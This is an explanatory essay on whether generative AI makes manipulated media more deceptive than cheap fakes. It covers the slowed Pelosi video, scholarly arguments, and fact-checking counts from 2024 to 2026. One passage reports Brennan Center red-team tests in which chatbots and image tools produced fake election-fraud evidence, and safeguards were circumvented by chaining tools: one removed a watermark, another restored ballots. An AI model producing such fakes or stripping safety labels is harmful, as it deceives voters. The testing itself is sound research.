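# Cheap fakes and deepfakes: does generative AI make manipulated media more deceptive?

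## The 2019 report and the slowed Pelosi video

A cheap fake is a misleading image, video or sound recording made with ordinary editing, staging or a false caption rather than machine learning. A deepfake is audio or visual media generated or altered with machine learning so that it appears to record something that did not happen. Researchers and journalists have argued since 2019 about which deserves more worry. The argument has intensified with the spread of generative AI, machine-learning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request.

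Media scholars Britt Paris and Joan Donovan popularized the term "cheap fake". Their report for the research institute Data & Society, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), traced decades of audiovisual manipulation and placed deepfakes at one end of the spectrum. Data & Society credits them with coining the term, but it was in print by 29 May 2019, about two weeks before they used it in an essay in the online magazine Slate and almost four months before the report came out.

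In 2019, the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe worked with the Israeli start-up CannyAI to make a deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, delivering a speech he never gave. The standard example of a cheap fake is a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down so that she seemed drunk. The simplest cheap fakes are out-of-context media, which are unaltered images or footage that someone presents as showing another event, time or place. Paris and Donovan describe a video that circulated in rural India with a false account of when it was made and what it showed. People used it to support rumours of child kidnapping, and violence followed.

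The meaning of "deepfake" has widened since the report. Paris and Donovan meant video that uses machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". The European Union's AI Act applies the word to AI-manipulated images, audio and video that resemble people, objects, places or events (Polytechnique Insights, *The scourge of manipulation*, 2025).

### The Pelosi video

On 22 May 2019 Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at a Washington conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. She said President Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a cover-up. According to PolitiFact, a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a three-minute clip of her remarks the same day. In the clip her speech is slow and slurred.

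The next day, the Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* reported that someone had slowed the recording to about 75 percent of its original speed. Slowing it that much also lowers the voice by about five semitones, which a listener would notice, and the maker seems to have raised the pitch afterwards to bring it closer to Pelosi's own. FactCheck.org's *Manipulated Video Targeting Pelosi Goes Viral* added that the maker had cropped the picture more tightly than the original. The Associated Press (2019) confirmed the slowing by comparing the clip side by side with C-SPAN footage, but said it was slowed "by 75 percent", which would leave Pelosi at a quarter of her normal speed. The Post could not establish who had made the clip.

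By the time of the Post's story, the Politics WatchDog version had drawn more than 1.4 million views, 32,000 shares and 16,000 comments, some calling Pelosi "drunk" and "a babbling mess". The Washington Times (2019) reported that the view count on Facebook had passed 2.5 million by Friday afternoon. By then Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, had linked to the video in a tweet he later deleted, asking "What is wrong with Nancy Pelosi?" and calling her speech pattern "bizarre". A few days after the story, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron and the journalist Quinta Jurecic pointed out in *About That Pelosi Video* (2019) that the Post had exposed the video hours before Giuliani shared it. They concluded that corrections usually fail to catch up with a salacious fake, even one that anybody can check against an authentic copy.

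YouTube removed the video on Thursday afternoon, saying it broke the company's policies. Its statement added that copies on YouTube "did not surface prominently" (Mother Jones, 2019). Facebook kept the video up, but told Kelly (2019), in *Facebook Begins Telling Users Who Try to Share Distorted Nancy Pelosi Video*, that it had "dramatically reduced" the video's distribution after fact-checkers rated it false, and that it was warning people who tried to share it. Monika Bickert, a Facebook vice president, defended the decision by saying that people should make their own informed choice about what to believe. According to Santa Clara University, Facebook's policy was to demote falsehoods and to delete them only if they came with threats, hate speech, incitement or personal harm. Facebook applied the same policy to the Zuckerberg deepfake a few weeks later and left that up too. YouTube, which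 had removed the cheap fake, also left the deepfake up, so neither company was basing its decisions on whether AI had been used.

The slowed Pelosi video is famous, but it is unclear how much it deceived people. View counts don't show how many viewers believed it, and some people watched because it was already notorious. Chesney and colleagues cite Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, for the figure that only 300 people on Twitter had watched it before news organisations began to report on it. Comments on Facebook show that some people took the slurring as real, or wrote as if they did. But nobody measured what viewers thought of Pelosi before and after watching, or compared the slowed clip with a deepfake of the same scene.

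Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at the time that it was "striking" how well such a simple edit could convince some viewers. He attributed this to people's willingness to believe the worst of those they disagree with. He also told the Post that deepfakes posed "a real threat".

Later accounts often confuse this video with other clips of Pelosi. On the evening of Thursday 23 May 2019, Trump tweeted a montage of her pauses and stumbles at a press briefing that day, taken from *Lou Dobbs Tonight*, a Fox Business programme. The Independent's *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* reported that the montage was about 30 seconds long, cut from 21 minutes. Trump did not share the slowed video at the time. A second slowed clip went viral in August 2020. Duke (2020), in *Video Does NOT Show Nancy Pelosi 'Blowed Out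 Of Her Mind'*, traced its footage to a news conference on 20 May 2020, and The Daily Dot reported that it had apparently appeared on TikTok before Facebook.

| When it spread | Footage | Edit | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2019 | Speech to a road builders' association | Slowed | A conservative YouTube channel |
| 22 May 2019 onwards | Center for American Progress event | Slowed to about 75 percent, pitch adjusted, cropped | Politics WatchDog, then Giuliani |
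| 23 May 2019 onwards | Press briefing of the same day | Pauses and stumbles cut together, no slowing reported | Fox Business, then Trump |
| August 2020 | News conference of 20 May 2020 | Slowed | TikTok and Facebook users |

Facebook had changed its rules between the two summers to specify which manipulated media it would remove. It still left the 2020 clip up, behind a label reading "partly false information". Farid objected, in The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*, that the new rule depended too narrowly on how a video was made. A plainly manipulated clip could mislead people and stay up because the ban didn't cover the tool used to make it.

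### The spectrum of techniques

Paris and Donovan place the ways of faking audiovisual evidence on a spectrum, with deepfakes at the left end. To their right is conventional editing, such as speeding up, slowing down, cutting and retouching in Photoshop, followed by methods that need no software, such as filming a lookalike or relabelling old footage. MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes a similar division from the Slate essay, between "easy conventional editing techniques" and "nontechnical manipulations like restaging or recontextualizing existing footage".

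Fakes require less technical sophistication and computing power from left to right along this line, and more people can produce them. In 2019, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* described the deepfake process as "the most computationally-reliant and also the least publicly accessible means" of making deceptive media. That ranking no longer holds because AI fakes have become cheaper. The Pelosi video is in the middle because its maker needed an editing program and some care with the pitch, while almost anyone could have relabelled the video in India.

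The line shows how hard a fake is to make, not how many people it will fool, and there is no reason to expect the two to match. Cheap fakes can even be harder to detect with forensic tools, which look for traces of alteration. A relabelled video has none, because, as Paris and Donovan put it, "there are no pixels out of order". Chesney and colleagues call cheap fakes comparatively easy to detect, but they are thinking of altered recordings of public events for which an authentic copy exists, such as C-SPAN's recording of Pelosi's speech. A person who receives an old video with a new caption first has to find out where it came from.

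Researchers can disagree about how to classify even a single clip. In November 2018 Sarah Sanders, the White House press secretary, shared a video of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta holding on to a microphone as an intern reached for it, and the White House withdrew his press pass. Chesney and colleagues say that a conspiracy theorist sped up the key moment to make it look like a blow. But Paris said in a talk the following month that somebody had converted the broadcast into an animated GIF, which dropped some of the frames and made Acosta's movements look choppier and more forceful. She still thought the clip was misleading, and suspected that whoever used it had chosen it for that reason.

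### What Paris and Donovan argue

The report's thesis is about evidence and power more than technique. Paris and Donovan write, "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence." Someone has to vouch for where a recording came from and persuade others of what it shows, and courts and newsrooms have rules and customs for doing so.

Paris (2018) used the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King to make the point in *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*, a talk that previewed the research while it was in progress. A bystander had filmed the beating in Los Angeles in 1991, and the prosecution had the video. The defence played it slowly in court, so that King's involuntary jerks under the blows could pass for attempts to get up, and asked the officers at each moment whether he was complying. The jury did not convict them of excessive force. One juror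 said afterwards that the slow video "made all the difference". The lawyers changed the interpretation of genuine footage, and everyone in the courtroom knew that the defence had slowed it, so this was hardly a fake in the sense of the Pelosi video.

From this the two authors conclude that a new medium unsettles the existing rules on what counts as proof and opens a contest over who gets to settle them, without changing how evidence works. Institutions step in and appoint experts, who gain what the report calls "juridical, economic, or discursive power". Where those experts work for people who are already powerful, power becomes more concentrated whatever the footage shows. Women, people of colour and LGBTQ people have the least say in the contest and so stand to lose the most from it.

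Paris and Donovan therefore distrust purely technical remedies. A detector that finds altered pixels would miss the relabelled Indian video, and it would give whoever operates it the final say on what counts as authentic. They want technical tools combined with social measures, and they want the groups most at risk to have some influence over the media systems used to judge evidence.

This argument rests on history and selected cases. Paris had collected 50 examples of manipulated video for the work in progress and sorted them into six types, choosing cases that illustrated the politics around them. Her later study, Paris (2021), in *Configuring Fakes*, drew on more than 200. Such collections can show that a technique has done harm and how, but they cannot show how common it is or how many more people a better fake would have deceived.

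### From the report to the rule of thumb

According to Data & Society's summary of the report, Paris and Donovan find that deepfakes "are no new threat to democracy". This could be read as a stronger claim than it is, because the emphasis belongs on "new". The summary adds that successful deception has never *necessarily* required advanced technology, which leaves open whether advanced technology helps. Paris and Donovan do not say in the summary or the report's opening statement that cheap fakes matter more than deepfakes, or that AI adds little. They write that both can blur the line between expression and evidence. In her 2018 talk, Paris called the wider field of manipulation more banal than deepfakes but "equally laden with risk".

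The Slate essay takes the same position. According to the passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Worried About DeepFakes?* (2019), panic over deepfakes overlooks the fact that a video need not come from AI to be dangerous. In *The deeper danger of deepfakes* (2019), an opinion piece for the New York Daily News, Paris likewise objected that the debate ignored the "relatively unsophisticated tactics" by which disinformation already spread. She also took deepfakes seriously for a reason that has little to do with deception. She said in the talk that the early pornographic ones would not fool anyone who looked closely but still harmed the women in them.

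Other writers went further than the 2019 report. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry cites a report by the broadcaster NPR that cheap fakes worked well enough to keep deepfakes mostly out of the 2020 US presidential election, and adds, "Who needs to spend money on AI when basic photoshopping will do?" The Casebook was run by the Harvard research group of Donovan, who co-wrote the 2019 report, so this rule of thumb developed close to her work even though the report does not contain it. (The same entry gives the 2019 Pelosi video a TikTok origin, which seems to belong to the 2020 one.) The media commentator Dan Kennedy long drew the same conclusion from the Pelosi video. In *Remember that ‘drunk Pelosi’ video?*, he writes, "Who needs deepfakes when gullible viewers will be fooled by such crap?", but concedes that better deepfakes have made him more worried. A headline in The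 Daily Beast's *Think Deepfakes Are Bad?* went furthest and called cheap fakes "Far More Dangerous".

The headline and the rule of thumb are different claims, and either could be true without the other. Cheap fakes might account for most deception even if AI adds a good deal more. Deepfakes might also become very common yet add nothing, if the people who make them would otherwise have made cheap fakes that worked just as well. The Pelosi video doesn't settle whether either claim is true. It shows that a simple fake can reach millions of people and convince some of them, which is the premise for the rule of thumb that generative AI adds little to the deception that would have occurred without it.

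## The argument that generative AI adds little

Testing the rule of thumb means estimating generative AI's marginal deceptive power, which is the amount of deception that occurs now minus the amount that would occur if nobody had generative AI.

Total deception is a product of three numbers:

deception = number of fakes × average viewers per fake × share of viewers deceived

The number of deceptions is the number of fakes, times the average viewers per fake, times the share of viewers who believe them. Marginal deceptive power is that number with AI minus that number without it. Both counts have to include cheap fakes as well as deepfakes, because AI may just replace one with the other. In an invented example, there are 1,000 fakes without AI, each has 2,000 viewers, and 5 percent of viewers believe them, which makes 100,000 deceptions. If AI doubles the number of fakes but they all compete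 for the same audience, average viewership halves and the total stays at 100,000. If the share deceived also rises to 6 percent, the total becomes 120,000, and marginal deceptive power is 20,000. The formula counts someone fooled twice as two deceptions, and it gives a false belief that lasts an afternoon the same weight as one that changes a vote.

Writers who think AI adds little rely on four premises: anyone could make the same fakes cheaply without AI; attention and distribution, rather than production, limit how far a fake spreads; people who want misinformation already have as much as they want; and polish matters little to an audience that already agrees with the message. If the total audience is fixed and the share deceived stays the same, AI adds little however many fakes it produces, so the premise about cost matters most if one of the others fails.

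### The cost of a fake

The main evidence on cost comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They sorted all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world by whether the maker meant to deceive, and found no deceptive intent in 39. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages at meetings with voters. The 39 also include parodies and chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions, so some of them may have misled people unintentionally.

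For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

Their best-known example is a robocall before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote. The call played a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. The number of fakes would have been the same, and the number of people reached depended on the calling operation, not on the source of the voice. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call could deceive only people who believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. This would have limited the share of people deceived by an impersonator's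 recording too. On these assumptions, the marginal deceptive power of the robocall is close to zero.

But this shows only that someone could have made the recording without AI, and the formula depends on whether they would have. An impersonator has to agree to the job and may later talk about it. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indian fact-checkers saw use of the voice-cloning software ElevenLabs fall off when the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was trivial, but paying it tied users to accounts that identified them. Hiring a voice actor carries a similar risk of being identified, on top of the few hundred dollars it costs. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer avoids that risk.

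A few hundred dollars per fake also adds up at scale. At $300 each, copying all 39 deceptive cases would cost $11,700, which most campaigns could afford, but a thousand fakes would cost $300,000. Before generative AI, influence operations needed a large staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election. Most of these were posts, memes and comments that people had to write, rather than faked footage.

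AI fakes, meanwhile, have become nearly free to make. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether popular AI tools would produce false evidence of election fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says the team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for such images to show that the work could scale. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, and the team fed them to the image and video tools.

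The safeguards were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, but a faster version then removed the watermark. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back.

When the Brennan Center ran its image prompts again in October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind the six generators, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. OpenAI's improvement may not extend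 far beyond those prompts. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published the same month, found that the company's new image generator made pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* put the figure for several popular tools at 41 percent, but the prompts and tools differed, so the two numbers don't show a trend.

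Although none of these tests measured whether voters would believe the images, they change what counts as cheap. In 2024 it made sense to ask how little it would cost to replicate a fake without AI, but by 2026 the cheapest way to get a picture of an event that never happened was to ask a chatbot for one. Only methods that involve no fabrication, such as putting a false caption on an old photograph, are still as cheap. The premise that fakes were already affordable without AI holds for a single fake like the robocall, but it is much weaker for a campaign that needs thousands.

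### Attention and distribution

More fakes produce more deception only if more people see them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that this is unlikely because human attention and the number of things that can go viral are both finite. AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but the bottleneck is reaching people. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, again call attention the main bottleneck and add that voters are already overwhelmed with messages during a campaign. They also don't expect a flood of AI content to confuse many people, since most get their news from a few sources they trust. They acknowledge that AI content could have more impact where few other messages circulate.

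The best reply to this argument comes from Daepp and colleagues. They held 55 interviews with 72 people, 64 hours in all, in two places with a great deal of online propaganda. In Taiwan, they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation, in the weeks around the election of 13 January 2024. Their interviews in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai in June 2024, just after India's national vote, also included people who make political content, such as influencers and consultants.

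The study's interviewees had seen few deceptive deepfakes of politicians. The study agrees with the sceptics about realism, which cheap fakes could often achieve already. The gains from AI were in producing many variations of a message, working in more languages, turning text into video and avoiding detection. An Indian influencer explained that captions from ChatGPT are more varied than those one hired writer would produce, so fact-checkers are less likely to notice that a campaign is paid for. People still did the posting, because their labour was cheap. AI therefore helps with distribution as well as production, since a post that escapes detection stays up and can reach more viewers.

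Campaigns can also buy distribution. Political campaigns in the study could hire influencers, pay content farms (businesses that build up online audiences for profit) or message voters directly on encrypted apps. A group with money and a reliable supply of new material can therefore get past some of the limits that stop an amateur. This can move attention towards falsehoods, even though it doesn't increase attention overall. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, described the effect to the researchers as "crowding out", and compared it to attacks that shut down a website by flooding it with requests. Because attention is finite, AI fakes may not all find viewers, but those that do may draw viewers away from accurate material.

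*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI’s impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, a different study despite its title, offers some direct evidence on volume. It compared the output of a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after the site adopted AI. With AI, the site produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Total deception would therefore have risen, unless the extra articles drew readers away from the site's other articles or from similar propaganda elsewhere. The study examined written articles, so the result may not carry over to images and video.

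The interviews in Taiwan and India can't show how large any of this is. Most participants were experts or elites rather than audience members, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. Much of what the participants describe also falls outside the formula. Indian consultants often made their AI images obviously artificial to avoid legal trouble and still expected them to persuade, though such images don't deceive viewers about what they show. When one paid operation publishes a thousand differently worded posts, the deception is about how many people hold an opinion.

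### Demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that extra misinformation would spread only if people wanted more than they could already find. Misinformation is free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumes very little, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users have the same access as everyone else but are more likely to seek it out because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

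Kapoor and Narayanan also conclude that new misinformation competes for the same attention. They add that earlier fears were largely not borne out. OpenAI held back the most capable versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, partly for fear of misinformation, and news outlets expected a flood of it when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. No one has documented large-scale persuasion of voters resulting from either model. This is consistent with the idea that demand for misinformation was already met, but it is equally consistent with the tools not yet being good enough or fear of prosecution deterring people.

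Even if there is already enough misinformation to meet general demand, it can fail to meet demand at a particular moment. Someone who has seen plenty of theories about rigged voting machines may still want footage of an attack that happened an hour ago. Daepp and colleagues found that political deepfakes appeared mostly during short periods when people's understanding of events was contested and changing quickly, such as border clashes and the media blackout before a vote. AI lets troll groups respond faster at such times. They can also put a new caption on old footage quickly, but only if they can find footage that fits.

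Generative AI also helps foreign operators target audiences that had been safe from them because the operators wrote the language badly. For years, mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters to Taiwan's traditional ones helped Taiwanese fact-checkers spot foreign influence operations. AI helps remove those mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of accounts that argued fluently in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English with Americans.

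The sceptics limit where their claims apply. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and say they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere, harmful or beneficial. The 2025 update covers only broadly democratic systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think their account of demand may apply best to polarised, close races in which the leading parties are equally able to reach voters, because voters there already have all the misinformation they want. Where one party has far more money or controls the media, AI might help the other side reach people it previously couldn't, or strengthen the dominant one.

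### Polish

The remaining premise is that better-looking fakes won't fool a larger share of the people who see them. Simon and Altay write that crude fakes are "good enough", because the people who share them care more about the story they support than about how well the fakes are made. A video that looks too professional may even seem less authentic. The source also matters more than the image quality, so a shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary social media account.

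The 2023 paper argues that because people see so much more reliable content than misinformation, misinformation's appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content before AI tipped the balance towards misinformation. This is a good answer to the fear that falsehood will overwhelm the news, but it does not show that AI adds little deceptive power. For example, a reader might see 50 reliable items for every misleading one. If AI makes misleading items 10 percent more appealing, the reader might see a tenth of an item more, and reliable news could match that gain by becoming 0.2 percent more appealing. The gap between reliable and misleading items would then be unchanged, but the reader would still see 10 percent more misinformation.

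The premise also depends on the audience already agreeing. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people outside a fake's target group will be extremely hard to convince, with or without AI. But some people who matter, such as news editors, are neither supporters nor opponents. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and try to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted by Ahmed, said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Polish mattered here because it got the stories past editors, and publication then gave them the outlet's credibility. AI can therefore make a source seem more trustworthy in this way, although Simon and Altay had written that it can hardly do so.

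Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that propagandists may see little reason to settle for crude fakes now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes rather than days, and that AI content will probably replace some of those fakes. They leave open whether the replacements will be more persuasive, or less so because they look too perfect.

### What the argument leaves out

The sceptics write about political misinformation, mostly in elections. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly set aside non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material and the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes are known to exist. They call these real dangers. Simon, Altay and Mercier likewise treat non-consensual pornography and scams as separate problems. They do discuss the liar's dividend, but argue that it doesn't depend on AI, since Donald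 Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017.

Scams are the most important exception to the argument that generative AI adds little to deception. Four of the 78 cases in the WIRED database were deepfakes of politicians used for financial fraud, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that more sophisticated videos could be more convincing in such cases. The premise that the audience already agrees with the message doesn't apply, because fraud victims usually have no prior loyalty to it.

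Daepp and colleagues try to explain why scam advertisements and sexual deepfakes spread widely while political deepfakes remained fairly rare. Indian influencers and campaign workers feared defamation charges and losing reputations they had spent years building. Scammers are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their risk, and the makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or unenforced. Realism may not be the main attraction even for scammers, because the researchers suggest that an implausible video can help them by putting off sceptical viewers who would only waste their time.

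## How common each kind of fake is

Early counts found far more cheap fakes than deepfakes, which supported the view that generative AI adds little. The largest count, the Google-led *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), used human raters to classify the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most published after 2016. About 80 percent of recent claims relied on an image, video or sound recording, and would have made no sense or been much weaker without it.

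When a claim relied on an image, the raters also recorded how the image misled people. Out-of-context media were the most common kind throughout, followed by images containing text that made the false claim. Altered and synthetic images were the least common. AI accounted for a tiny share of these until early 2023, when its share began to rise quickly. When data collection ended in November 2023, AI images were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits, but simple methods such as false captions still accounted for most misleading images.

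The raters classified only images in this way, although video already featured in more than 60 percent of the claims that relied on media. They also marked an image as AI-made only if the fact-check said so, so they would have missed any that the fact-checker did not recognise. Dufour and colleagues take the lasting popularity of false context as a sign that it works, but they did not measure what viewers believed. False captions might be popular simply because they are easy to make.

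Cheap fakes also outnumbered AI fakes in counts from the 2024 elections. The ratio was about 7 to 1 in the News Literacy Project's data on the United States, about 10 to 1 in one Indian fact-checker's count, and more than 20 to 1 in Bangladesh.

### The AI share of fact-checks

More recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checkers. Every month it asks members how many articles they published and how many of those dealt with content made or altered with AI. Dividing the second number by the first gives the AI share of fact-checks. The figures below cover the EU and Norway, where 30 to 35 organisations reply in a typical month.

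The share reached 10 percent in June 2025, a record at the time. It rose to 12 percent in October, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025), and to 14 percent in November (EDMO, 2025). It was 16 percent in December, about 20 percent in January 2026, 17 percent in February and 20 percent again in March. EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) put it at 11 percent in May. By July it was back up to 18 percent, according to Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026), which used EDMO's data. It dropped again in August, and EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reported 15 percent for September.

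| Selected months | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

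In its report on October 2025, EDMO expected the share to keep rising. It rose for three months, but has since gone up and down, and in September 2026 it was only three points higher than in October 2025. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the share fell in April because there was no crisis or big event like those of the previous three months, and because OpenAI had discontinued its video app Sora. Neither reason explains the later months well. The share recovered by July without Sora, and it fell in August even though a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, had pushed immigration to about 22 percent of fact-checks.

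The AI content ranges from trivial to serious. Much of it in October 2025 was what EDMO calls "AI slop", such as videos of animals rescuing babies, which people post to earn money from views. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in June 2026 mainly to a trend for AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. One popular video showed a fan dressed as Hitler at a Germany match. The June count also includes fabricated "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks.

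### The wars with Iran

Before AI video became popular, fakes about wars mostly relied on out-of-context media. This changed in June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. According to EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025), AI videos of the conflict were the most widespread false content across EDMO's network that month. Some showed invented destruction at Ben Gurion airport, near Tel Aviv. Old footage of other conflicts also circulated, as did clips from war video games, including one that supposedly showed an Israeli F-35 fighter being shot down.

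EDMO thinks the likely cause was that realistic AI video had become easy and cheap to make. It adds that real footage was scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places hit. That left fewer suitable clips to relabel, although some fakes evidently used old footage or video game clips instead.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in March the war accounted for 665 of the network's 1,690 fact-checks, or 39 percent. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes AI images of an Israeli battalion surrendering to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, and AI videos of strikes on Tel Aviv. People also passed off old, unrelated photos as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh, and dismissed some genuine footage as AI-generated.

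EDMO doesn't split the fakes about either war by method, but its totals limit how many could have involved AI. In March 2026 the network published 338 articles about AI content on all subjects, so at most 51 percent of the 665 war articles can have featured AI. The real figure must be lower, because some of the 338 were about other subjects, such as the Hungarian election. For June 2025 the same calculation gives a maximum of 69 percent, or 147 of 212.

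Comparing March with April 2026 gives a rough estimate. War articles fell from 665 to 174, while articles on other subjects rose from 1,025 to 1,470. Suppose that AI featured in the same proportion of war articles in both months, *w*, and in the same proportion of other articles, *n*. Then:

665*w* + 1,025*n* = 338

174*w* + 1,470*n* = 236

By this calculation, about 32 percent of war articles and 12 percent of the rest involved AI. If AI use fell across all subjects in April, perhaps because Sora had closed, the March figure for war would be somewhat below 32 percent. AI was probably much more common in fakes about the war than in other false claims, but most fact-checks about the war did not involve AI.

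### What the counts leave out

When the AI share is 15 percent, the other 85 percent includes plain text claims as well as cheap fakes. In October 2025, for example, a false story that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had legalised incest circulated in six countries.

The Google survey allows a rough correction. If 80 percent of EDMO's 1,361 articles in June 2026 involved media, as in that survey, then about 879 of those would not have dealt with AI and 210 would, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The ratio in the 2024 election counts was 7 to 1 or more. But the survey covered only English-language fact-checks up to 2023, and not all media attached to a false claim are cheap fakes.

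Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and novelty seems to influence their choices. Dufour and colleagues counted how many separate fact-checks each misleading image attracted. For AI images, the number rose sharply in early 2023, around the time a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and later fell to about the level for ordinary photo edits. Anyone counting fact-checks that spring would have overestimated how many different AI images were circulating. But fact-checkers may fail to recognise the most convincing AI fakes, which would make the measured AI share too low.

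EDMO's count also gives every article equal weight, no matter how many people saw the fake or believed it.

### A check by random sampling

A research project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback avoids some of these problems by sampling posts directly. For the *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, the team searched six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025.

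The team then drew 500 posts at random for each platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged which posts contained misinformation, and which of those used AI images or video. The last column below multiplies the two results to estimate how much of what people saw on these topics was AI misinformation.

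| Platform | Misinformation, share of posts | AI share of misinformation | AI misinformation, share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | none found | none found |

EDMO's 12 percent for the same month falls within the range in the third column, so fact-checkers' choices do not seem to distort the AI share greatly. An exact comparison isn't possible because the results vary so much by platform. Part of that variation arises because TikTok and YouTube carry only video, whereas the other platforms carry more text, and the team did not try to identify AI-written text.

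Health accounted for 57 percent of the AI misinformation on TikTok and 61 percent on YouTube. One YouTube video featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI character in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her, who claimed that honey can raise testosterone in humans. The video had about 61,700 views, and its channel made money by posting only AI videos of her. The video had no label identifying her as synthetic. Across all the platforms, only 16.5 percent of the AI misinformation had a visible AI label.

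### Replacement or addition

The formula for marginal deceptive power requires the number of fakes that exist only because of AI, which even an exact AI share would not show. EDMO's figures for June 2026 illustrate how much the result depends on that number. Of the 1,361 articles, 210 dealt with AI content and 1,151 did not. This example assumes that the number of fakes in circulation is proportional to the number of articles.

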